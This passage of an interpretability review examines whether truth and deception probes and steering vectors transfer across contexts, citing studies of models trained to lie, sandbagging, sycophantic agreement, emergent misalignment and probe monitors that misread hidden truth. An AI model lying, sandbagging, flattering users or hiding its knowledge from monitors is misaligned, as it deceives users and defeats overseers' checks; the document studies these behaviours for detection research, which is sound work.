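$$x' = x-(w\cdot x)\,w,$$

which sets the activation's score along $w$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. The first general direction had an accuracy between 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the general directions, and then directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

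In a second experiment, they erased the information that a linear probe could use for one truth type, then retrained probes on the rest. The retrained probes still worked on their own domains but failed on the erased type, as expected, and on some, but not all, of the others. This suggests that groups of domains share truth directions. Erasing a single direction common to all domains should have disabled every probe, while erasing one used by only one domain should not have affected the others.

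The domain-specific directions are harder to interpret than the shared ones. A direction that separates true from false only for fictional claims might encode fictional truth or some pattern in how the language model wrote the claims. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such patterns. When a direction transfers to other datasets, that is some evidence that it doesn't reflect a quirk of one dataset. Domain-specific directions lack this evidence because they are selected for failing to transfer.

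### Why the general direction steered badly

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-8B at layer 15. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%.

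They suggest that the general direction is just a sum of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. This doesn't quite explain why the general direction lowered the difference, since adding a sum of helpful directions should still help, only less. They also suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions. That fits better, because the sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more.

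A third possibility is that directions that detect a property well often steer the model poorly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. But the domain-specific directions in Ying and colleagues' experiment were also probe weights, so this can't fully explain the gap. Because the effects are so small and were measured at one layer on one kind of question, the −0.07 is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a general representation of truth.

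### Restoring transfer with a few components

If a failed probe has picked the wrong direction, restricting the directions it can use might repair it. Yoo and Skapars tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML workshop, 2026). They trained on role-played deception and tested on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). To restrict the directions, they computed the *principal components* of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and trained probes on small subsets of the first 100.

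| Probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test context itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A second insider-trading dataset was less informative because the original probe already scored 0.874 on it. Across the three tests, selecting components with labels required only 8 to 15 components on average. The probe's weights still came entirely from role-play, so at first sight the role-play data contained almost everything needed to detect the other kinds of deception.

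Yoo and Skapars describe the third row as an upper bound because the search used labels from the test context. Besides inflating the score, the search could make a probe appear to transfer even if its training labels had nothing to do with deception. Each component's weight would then have the right sign for the test context about half the time, and a search through 100 components could keep the ones that did. Scoring the result on held-out examples from the same context doesn't prevent this. A useful control would be to run the same search on a probe trained for an unrelated property, such as formality.

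The second row avoids this problem because a language model judged whether each component's contrast would generalise by reading the training examples at its two extremes, without seeing the test data. This closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading, which is good evidence that the original probe had missed something the two contexts share. It closed only 25% of the gap on sandbagging, so the sandbagging transfer may also have failed for other reasons.

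### Backwards rankings

A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 separates the labels as well as one with an AUROC of 0.95 once its predictions are flipped, so the information is still present when transfer reverses. The reversal usually means that the probe detects something that correlates positively with the property in one context and negatively in the other.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was near 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because they belong together in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of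 probe transferred well. A researcher would therefore report opposite encodings of truth in affirmative and negated statements after looking only at layer 7, but a shared encoding after looking only at the middle layers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* studies a confound that is especially likely to affect deception monitors. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model's task is to tell allies the true value and rivals the other one. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

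Reinforcement learning trained a Gemma-2-9B model to lie to rivals on every trial. The true value was clearly still readable from the final-layer activations with rivals, where a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC for truth of 1.000. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. The mixed training set was about twice as large and included labelled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.

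Retraining the probe can also create an apparent change. The same paper reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts, with a new ally-only probe trained for each. The AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts reversed the model's encoding of the truth. A single frozen probe, trained under one further prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On the prompt with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified allies perfectly.

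Retraining the probe sometimes works better than freezing the direction. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a frozen direction fell to 0.282 in one test, while retrained probes reached 1.000. The main results also show less than the word "truth" suggests, because the prompt stated the value and the probe may have read a retained copy of it. The model may not use what the mixed probe reads, since adding that probe's direction to the Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

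The same ambiguity probably contributes to the AUROC of 0.28 in Ying and colleagues' study. For four of their five truth types, the user asks the model for a fact, so a false claim also fails to do what the user asked. In the expectation-inverted data, the user expects false claims, and true ones count as lies. A probe that tracked literal falsehood would reverse between the two kinds of data, even if the model encoded falsehood identically in both. The joint probe did well on both, so it must have relied on something other than literal truth, perhaps whether a statement violated the user's expectations.

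### Factuality that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, observed reversals within a single conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer and trained a probe to detect the factual one. For a set of questions, they added up the margins

$$\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-),$$

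where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ the factual answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ the other answer. A negative total means that the non-factual answers look more factual to the probe.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The margin became negative within a few turns. They suspected that the probe had learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is normally also the factual one. They therefore retrained it on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that worked with or without the instruction.

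The retrained probe still flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margins for general science questions stayed roughly the same, while those for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margins swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when they were about a language model gaining consciousness.

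The reversal could mean that the model's representation of the facts changed, or that the direction never represented factuality. The model did not reverse its whole encoding of factuality, because the same direction still sorted the general questions correctly in the same conversation. Three possibilities remain. The direction may track what the model treats as true, and the conversation changed that for a few claims. It may instead track what the current speaker would assert, which matches the facts until the model takes on an unusual role. Or the facts about chakras may still be readable, but along a different direction.

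The behaviour fits either of the first two possibilities. The model answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none of them after it, while its accuracy on general questions only fell from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, and the argument between two copies supports it, because it would be odd for a model's view of the facts to reverse with every message. Training the probe on opposite day doesn't exclude this explanation, because it separates factuality only from a blanket instruction to give wrong answers, not from everything else that determines what a character would say. To test the third possibility, one could train a probe on topic-specific questions within some conversations and see whether it recovers the factual answers in others.

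Role-play doesn't always change a truth probe's scores this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures and tested claims that the figures would have believed but that we now know are false. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, with a cosine of about 0.58 between probes trained before and after. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used a retrained probe, but checked that the original one gave an equal or larger shift. When the original and retrained probes agree like this, the shift is unlikely to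 be an artefact of retraining.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, it pushed the model towards "no". After the consciousness conversation, it worked much as it did without one. An intervention tested on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction, because the steering direction came from a different token than the directions that flipped.

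### Evidence of a real difference

To claim that the model represents a property differently in B, researchers should first show that a probe trained in B works there. Otherwise, the transfer may have failed only because the property isn't readable at that layer or token. They should then show that a joint probe, trained on enough examples from each context, fails in at least one of them. They should compute its AUROC within each context so that a constant shift between the two doesn't count as a failure. This test is demanding because, as the table of angles shows, a joint probe could work in both contexts even if the model encoded the property along perpendicular directions.

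Erasure can detect that kind of difference. If researchers remove the directions that work in both contexts and new probes still succeed in B but not in A, something is specific to B. To rule out a quirk of the dataset, they need a second, independently built set of examples from B. For example, a direction found in one collection of unprompted lies should also work on another such collection but fail on instructed lies.

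Neither test means much if the labels are confounded. Both contexts need examples in which the true answer differs from the one the prompt asks for or the user expects, such as honest answers given despite an order to lie. If a probe trained on such examples still reverses, the reversal can't be explained by labels that track truth in one context and obedience in the other. Even then, the reversal only shows a difference in what an observer can read from the activations. The later layers might respond to both encodings in the same way, as toy network 2 does with $a$ and $b$.

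## What steering-vector transfer shows

Unlike a probe transfer, a steering transfer can show how the later layers respond to two encodings. If a vector extracted from instructed lies also makes a model lie without being told to, the later layers must respond to that vector in both contexts. Researchers often go further and infer that the model uses the same representation in both contexts without steering.

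To see what this inference needs, let $m$ be a margin that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a false answer minus that of the true one. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of the vector $v_A$ to an activation in context B changes the margin by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\,(g_B\cdot v_A),$$

where $g_B$ lists how much the margin rises per unit added to each coordinate. The later layers determine $g_B$, but the formula has no term for how lies and honest answers in B ordinarily differ. A transfer can therefore succeed even if the model never moves along $v_A$ when it lies in B. For example, a vector that raises the probability of the word "no" at the last layer would produce false denials in almost any context.

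### One direction in several misaligned models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Other datasets, such as bad medical advice, have the same effect.

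Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether models that became misaligned through different datasets share a direction. They calculated the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then removed that direction from the activations of other misaligned models. The models can share coordinates because they started from the same weights. The directions from different models mostly had cosines above 0.8 with each other, and removing one model's direction suppressed misaligned behaviour in others.

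Removing a direction gives better evidence of what a model normally uses than adding one, because it takes away something the model produced itself. Removal can still produce the expected result by disrupting more than intended. Nadaf found a set of "persona" directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training, by having the model read identical responses after a system prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Anything that blocked that learning entirely would have prevented the broad misalignment too, so the 0% doesn't show that these directions carry the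 broad misalignment in particular.

Nadaf's reverse test avoids this problem. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers, which became more frequent as the steering strength increased, reaching 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each version, they copied the output of each of 368 attention heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas three random selections of five heads would almost never share even one. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned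 answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. These rates come from just nine prompts.

The shared direction does not extend to every training format, though. The datasets on medicine, finance and extreme sports use the same format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also compared directions from models trained on other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. In a Qwen model, training on the bad medical advice rewritten as code completions produced a direction whose cosine with the original medical one was only 0.46.

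They then ran a removal test on the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the second removal should have left the medical direction almost intact. The increase therefore probably came from something else that the insecure-code direction affects, perhaps the model's ordinary caution. They didn't try removing an unrelated direction, which would show whether many other removals have the same effect. A direction that transfers among models trained on bad advice is not evidence that a single direction works for emergent misalignment in general.

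### Agreeing with true claims and with false ones

Steering can also be evidence that one label covers several things. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true one (genuine agreement), and lavishly praising the user. For example, a model agrees sycophantically if it goes along with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that a false answer wouldn't just reflect ignorance.

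For each behaviour, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between examples that showed it and all the others on each of nine datasets, then extracted the main direction common to the nine differences. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell from layer 10 onwards, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

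The two kinds of agreement would look the same to a researcher who examined only layer 5 and different to one who examined only layer 25. The early layers seem to encode that the answer matches the user's claim before the model has related the claim to its stored knowledge. Their representations may realign because both kinds of agreement lead the model to write the user's answer.

But the low cosine at layer 25 doesn't rule out a shared agreement variable. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the model agrees and −1 when it disagrees, and another is $s$ when the claim is true and $-s$ when it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then $(1,-s)$ and genuine agreement is $(1,s)$. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each gives directions proportional to $(1,-s)$ and $(1,s)$, with a cosine of

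$$\frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

This falls from 0.99 when $s$ is 0.07 to 0.07 when $s$ is 0.93. The whole drop could therefore come from the model's information about the claim's truth getting stronger, with no change in the agreement coordinate.

Steering might show whether a model uses a single variable for sycophantic and genuine agreement, since changing that variable should affect both. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic agreement direction, the model agreed with more false claims, but its genuine agreement and praise changed little. Subtracting the genuine agreement direction made it agree with fewer true claims, with little change in sycophantic agreement. Smaller models from two families behaved similarly.

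These results are less decisive than they look because a single agreement variable would also produce them. Without steering, the model agreed with essentially every true claim and no false ones. Turning the variable up would therefore increase only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and turning it down would reduce only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already at zero.

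Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also holds on harder benchmarks, including one that doesn't require the model to know the answer. These results are better evidence, because rates on those benchmarks should have more room to move up or down. A direct test would start with a model that agrees with about half of the false claims and half of the true ones. The separation between praise and agreement is more convincing, because sycophantic agreement barely rose when they added the praise direction, even though it had plenty of room to rise.

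### Vectors that the later layers ignore

If steering works, there is a further question of whether it has found the right vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't answer it. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output rises per unit added to each coordinate of the activation. For a small push, adding $\alpha v$ changes the outputs by about $\alpha Jv$. If the later layers ignore some vector $v_0$, then $Jv_0=0$, and

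$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv.$$

The vectors $v$, $v+v_0$, $v+2v_0$ and infinitely many others therefore steer the model identically, so no test of the output can distinguish them.

If a model's activations have three coordinates and its output depends only on the sum of the first two, then adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 5) has the same effect, because each raises that sum by 1. Yet the first vector has a cosine similarity of only 0 with the second and 0.20 with the third.

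The algebra is correct for a single $J$, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that doesn't affect the later layers' output in one context may affect it in another. Testing a steering vector in more contexts therefore narrows down the candidate directions, so transfer tests are worth running even though they can't identify a unique one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested how much of this freedom real models have. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they built a difference-of-means vector $v$ for each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. They then compared text steered by $v$ with text steered by $v$ plus a random vector perpendicular to it. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and researchers conventionally call differences below 0.2 negligible. They also compared $v$ with the direction along which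 activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but trait scores for the steered text still differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

These differences would also be small if the steering were too weak to affect the text much. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that the vectors reliably shifted behaviour, but their effect sizes compare one steered condition with another, not with unsteered text. When two vectors that point in substantially opposite directions produce nearly the same sentiment, the simplest explanation may be that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

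Their measurements of the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) suggest that the later layers did not ignore the random vectors. If they had, a perpendicular vector of the same length as $v$ should barely have changed the logits. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, it changed them between 54% and 105% as much as $v$ did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath focus on a different comparison. They divide the change from adding the perpendicular vector to $v$ by the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length, and the result is always below 1. That would happen even if the model responded equally to every direction. Adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by one length, but replacing $v$ with a perpendicular vector moves it by $\sqrt2$ lengths, so the expected ratio is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's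 were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because $v$ changed the logits more than a random vector did, which is evidence that the direction matters in Llama.

### Does any large push work?

We can find out how much the direction matters by trying other vectors of the same size. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of a few attention heads while a model follows worked examples of a task. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on translating English words into Spanish, and Qwen2.5-7B on putting verbs into the past tense. Each test prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the vector had to restore the right behaviour.

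In the results below, 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations of an unshuffled prompt at every later layer. Within each model, all five vectors have the same length.

| Vector added | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Another task's vector | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Average change from shuffled to unshuffled prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
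| That change for the same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Random vector | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering vectors are largely interchangeable. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well. If the only comparison had been a random vector, Qwen's result of 0.544 would have looked fairly specific to the task, so a good control set needs vectors that carry information about something else.

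Even Llama's result doesn't show that the vector recreated a state the model normally uses. The vectors were 26 times as long as the typical change in activation between shuffled and unshuffled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect (0.017 and 0.007). Copying in the real activation from the unshuffled prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. The information the model normally uses to identify the task could be spread over several layers or tokens, and the large vector could produce the same answer through a different mechanism.

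Shih and colleagues also checked whether such a vector carries an abstract signal to give the correct answer. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched the labels. If $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the vector's pushes towards the first label under the two assignments, then

$$S=\frac{g_0-g_1}{2},\qquad T=\frac{g_0+g_1}{2}.$$

$S$ is the part of the push that follows the meaning of the labels, and $T$ is the part that stays with the same label whatever it means. A push towards the correct answer would make $S$ positive, but $S$ was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. $T$ was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the label assignments on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so both models could mostly do the relabelled task.

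The same test would also work for a deception vector. A researcher could let "A" stand for the true answer and "B" for the false one, then swap the letters. If the vector makes the model choose falsehoods, it should favor "B" before the swap and "A" after it, but if it promotes particular words, the favored letter should stay the same.

Shih and colleagues also produced an edit that does behave like a change of state. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each move. They then changed one bit of the current state in the activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's prediction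 usually changed to match.

A function vector also produced the intended next state 64% of the time in the first version. But it was more than twice as long as the successful edit and had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with it. The two interventions would have looked much the same from their outputs alone.

### Transfer without a shared direction

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give an example of vectors that do similar things but point in different directions. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. They then used four methods to build steering vectors meant to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. Two of the methods took a difference of means, and the other two searched for a vector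 that made suitable text more likely.

In Gemma-3 12B, the only one of three models in which steering worked reliably, all four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points on the MMLU exam questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, where the methods also had similar effects. Each difference-of-means vector had a cosine of at most 0.04 in absolute value with each of the other two vectors.

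Vectors also transferred between datasets. The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with how well steering worked in the test setting (0.97 across datasets and 0.87 across types of cue), but only weakly with how well the vector worked in its original setting (0.22 and 0.11). The first two correlations were high partly because the same test questions were reused. With separate halves of the questions, they fell to 0.75 and 0.41, partly because the halves were smaller.

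Two perpendicular vectors can both push the output the same way, as in toy network 2. By the formula for $\Delta m$, the size of the effect then depends heavily on $g_B$, which is a property of the test setting.

Another possibility is that almost any disturbance makes Gemma mention the cue more often. The effect on MMLU was 28, 26 and 28 points at doses of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, but a small push along a meaningful direction should have more effect when it is tripled. On GPQA, steering added a mention of the cue to 22% of answers and removed one from 16%, which looks a lot like random disturbance. On MMLU the figures were 29% and 3%, so steering there mostly added mentions. The experiments did not include a random vector of the same length, so it is hard to know whether the steering vectors' content mattered.

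### Detecting a state and controlling it

A successful probe transfer and a successful steering transfer are often evidence about different things, because a direction that detects a behaviour may not control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5, a linear probe perfectly distinguished the two kinds of question, yet the model made up answers to most of the questions about invented things.

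If the model used the difference of means between invented and real cases, adding it should lead to more refusals, but it led to fewer. The direction that did increase refusals was the difference between the model's output weights for words that typically open a refusal and those for words that open an ordinary answer. Its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06. A second detection direction, also built from output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction and partly worked, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

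Galeone and colleagues also found a case where one direction both detects and controls a behaviour. Gemma normally puts code-block markers around JSON data. A single direction from the output weights distinguished answers with markers from answers without them, and adding it removed the markers on every query. None of 100 random directions had this effect. Yet a direction built from the activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. A low cosine between detector and controller therefore doesn't show whether a behaviour is easy to steer.

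The gap extends beyond invented facts. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for the values a text emphasises had an average absolute cosine of 0.025 to 0.037 with the difference vectors used for steering. This is partly because a probe corrects for other variation in the data, as in Marks and Tegmark's example of truth and formality.

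A probe trained on one kind of lying could transfer to another because the activations in both cases reflect that the model knows the truth, while a steering vector could transfer because it makes an evasive opening more likely. Together, these results would be evidence for a single variable only if a researcher showed that the same direction detects and controls both kinds of lying.

### What a steering transfer supports

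If a steering vector derived from A also works in B, that is direct evidence of a shared effect at the layer, steering strengths and prompts tested. It doesn't establish that A and B share a direction, since perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, or that they share information, since a vector can change behaviour in B even when B's own activations don't vary along it. Transfer is some evidence that A and B share a variable, but adding a large vector can change behaviour through a route that the model never normally uses. Removing a direction gives better evidence than adding one.

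Four controls make the evidence stronger. The first is to steer with other vectors of the same size, both random ones and ones for unrelated properties. To test a deception vector, a researcher could compare it with vectors for formality or for playing a character. If those also make the model lie in B, the transfer has little to do with deception.

Researchers should also test transfer in both directions. Suppose lying depends on coordinate $a$ in context A but on $a+b$ in context B, with vectors $v_A=(1,0)$ and $v_B=(0,1)$. Then $v_A$ affects lying in both contexts, but $v_B$ affects it only in B. Subtracting each vector as well as adding it also helps, on prompts where the behaviour occurs only some of the time, because a rate already at 0% or 100% can hide an effect.

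Side effects matter because steering can have the same intended effect in two contexts even if all its other effects differ. Such side effects can also be hard to spot. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests left their general abilities and their refusals of harmful requests intact, but made them substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

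Researchers should compare the length of a steering vector with the size of the change that occurs naturally. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that steering can produce activations that no prompt would. That alone doesn't weaken the evidence from steering much, since there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and almost any point in a continuous space will fall between the activations they produce. The distance from those activations matters more. If instructed lies and honest answers typically differ by a length of 3 at some layer, a vector of length 3 that makes the model lie in both contexts is much better evidence about ordinary lying than one of length 200.

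## Swapping activations between contexts

A swap doesn't require anyone to choose a steering strength, because the value it inserts is one the model produced itself on another input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether instructed and unprompted lying are interchangeable inside a model. An interchange intervention would go like this:

1. Choose a source from one context, such as an instructed lie about a bank balance, and a base from the other, such as an honest answer about a gearbox from a model with a motive to lie.
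2. Run the model on the source and save the activation $s$ at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run the model on the base as far as the same layer and the matching token, where the activation is $b$.
4. Replace part of $b$ with the corresponding part of $s$, and leave the rest alone.
5. Let the later layers finish, and read the answer.

If the swapped part carries something like "mislead the user", the model should now lie about the gearbox. If it talks about bank balances instead, the swap also moved information about the topic. If it stays honest, the swapped part isn't enough to make it lie in the gearbox context, though some other part might be.

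Two states are functionally equivalent only if the rest of the model does the same thing with either one. A swap checks this by replacing one state with the other and running the rest of the model. Similarity scores and probes don't involve the later layers. Steering does, but it may shift the activation to a state that occurs in neither context. Of the four tests, a swap across contexts is therefore the most direct test of whether two states are interchangeable.

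The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*, which compares a network with a simple algorithm. In the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, one algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. On a base where both pairs match, it answers yes. If we replace its result for the first pair with the result from a source whose first pair differs, it answers no. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the corresponding swaps in the network always have the same effect on its answer. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. I'll call this share *swap accuracy*.

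### Learning which direction to swap

Researchers seldom know in advance which part of an activation to swap. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it from the model's outputs. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used the one-dimensional version, which edits the base activation to

$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a,$$

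where $a$ is a direction of length 1. The edit gives $b$ the source's value along $a$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged. For example, let $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and $s = (7, 0)$. Then $b\cdot a$ is 2.2 and $s\cdot a$ is 4.2, so the edit adds 2 units of $a$ and gives $b' = (2.2, 3.6)$, whose value along $a$ is 4.2.

To learn $a$, the researcher freezes the model's weights and starts from an arbitrary direction. Each training step performs some swaps, measures the probability the model gives to the answer that the source's value should produce, and adjusts $a$ to raise that probability. Unlike probe training, DAS therefore optimizes the direction to make the swap work. The researcher then freezes $a$ and tests it in a context not used in training.

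Testing a direction from context A in context B can mean two things. The researcher can learn the direction in A and then swap values along it between two inputs from B. They can also take the value itself from an input in A and put it into an input from B. Suppose the coordinate along the direction is 0 for honest answers, 1 for instructed lies and 3 for unprompted lies. The later layers produce a lie when the coordinate exceeds 0.5 in the instructed context, but only when it exceeds 2 in the unprompted one. A direction learned on instructed lies then passes the first test, because moving a 3 from an unprompted lie into an honest unprompted answer produces a lie. It fails the second, because moving a 1 from an instructed lie into the same answer leaves it honest. Two contexts can therefore share a direction that has a causal role in both without their values being interchangeable.

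### Sentences with a missing object

The filler-gap study tests whether language models process different grammatical constructions through one mechanism. In "I know who the man liked", the verb has no object after it because "who" is already its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object. A model that keeps track of the filler should therefore predict a full stop after "liked" in the first sentence and a word such as "him" in the second.

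Boguraev and colleagues built sentence templates for seven constructions with this property: embedded questions after "know", embedded questions after "wonder", direct questions, restrictive relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"), pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was…") and topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). They learned directions at each layer and word position in three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the leave-one-out design, they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh. They scored each swap by how much it raised the likelihood of the source's continuation relative to the base's.

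At every position in single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on held-out constructions than on either of two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement (whether "is" or "are" should follow), which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, such as "liked" and "ran", so the two possible continuations were again "him" and a full stop.

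The second control tests whether the direction merely promotes full stops, since such a direction would transfer among many of the constructions. Before the verb, the control's source and base don't differ in any way that bears on the answer, so a swap has no relevant difference to carry over, and only the result at the verb counts against the full-stop explanation.

Transfer was weaker when one set of sentences used "who" and the other "what", even within a single construction, although grammatical theory usually treats the gap as the same in both. The learned direction therefore seems to carry some information about the filler as well as its presence. When left out of training, embedded questions and relative clauses benefited less than the other constructions did.

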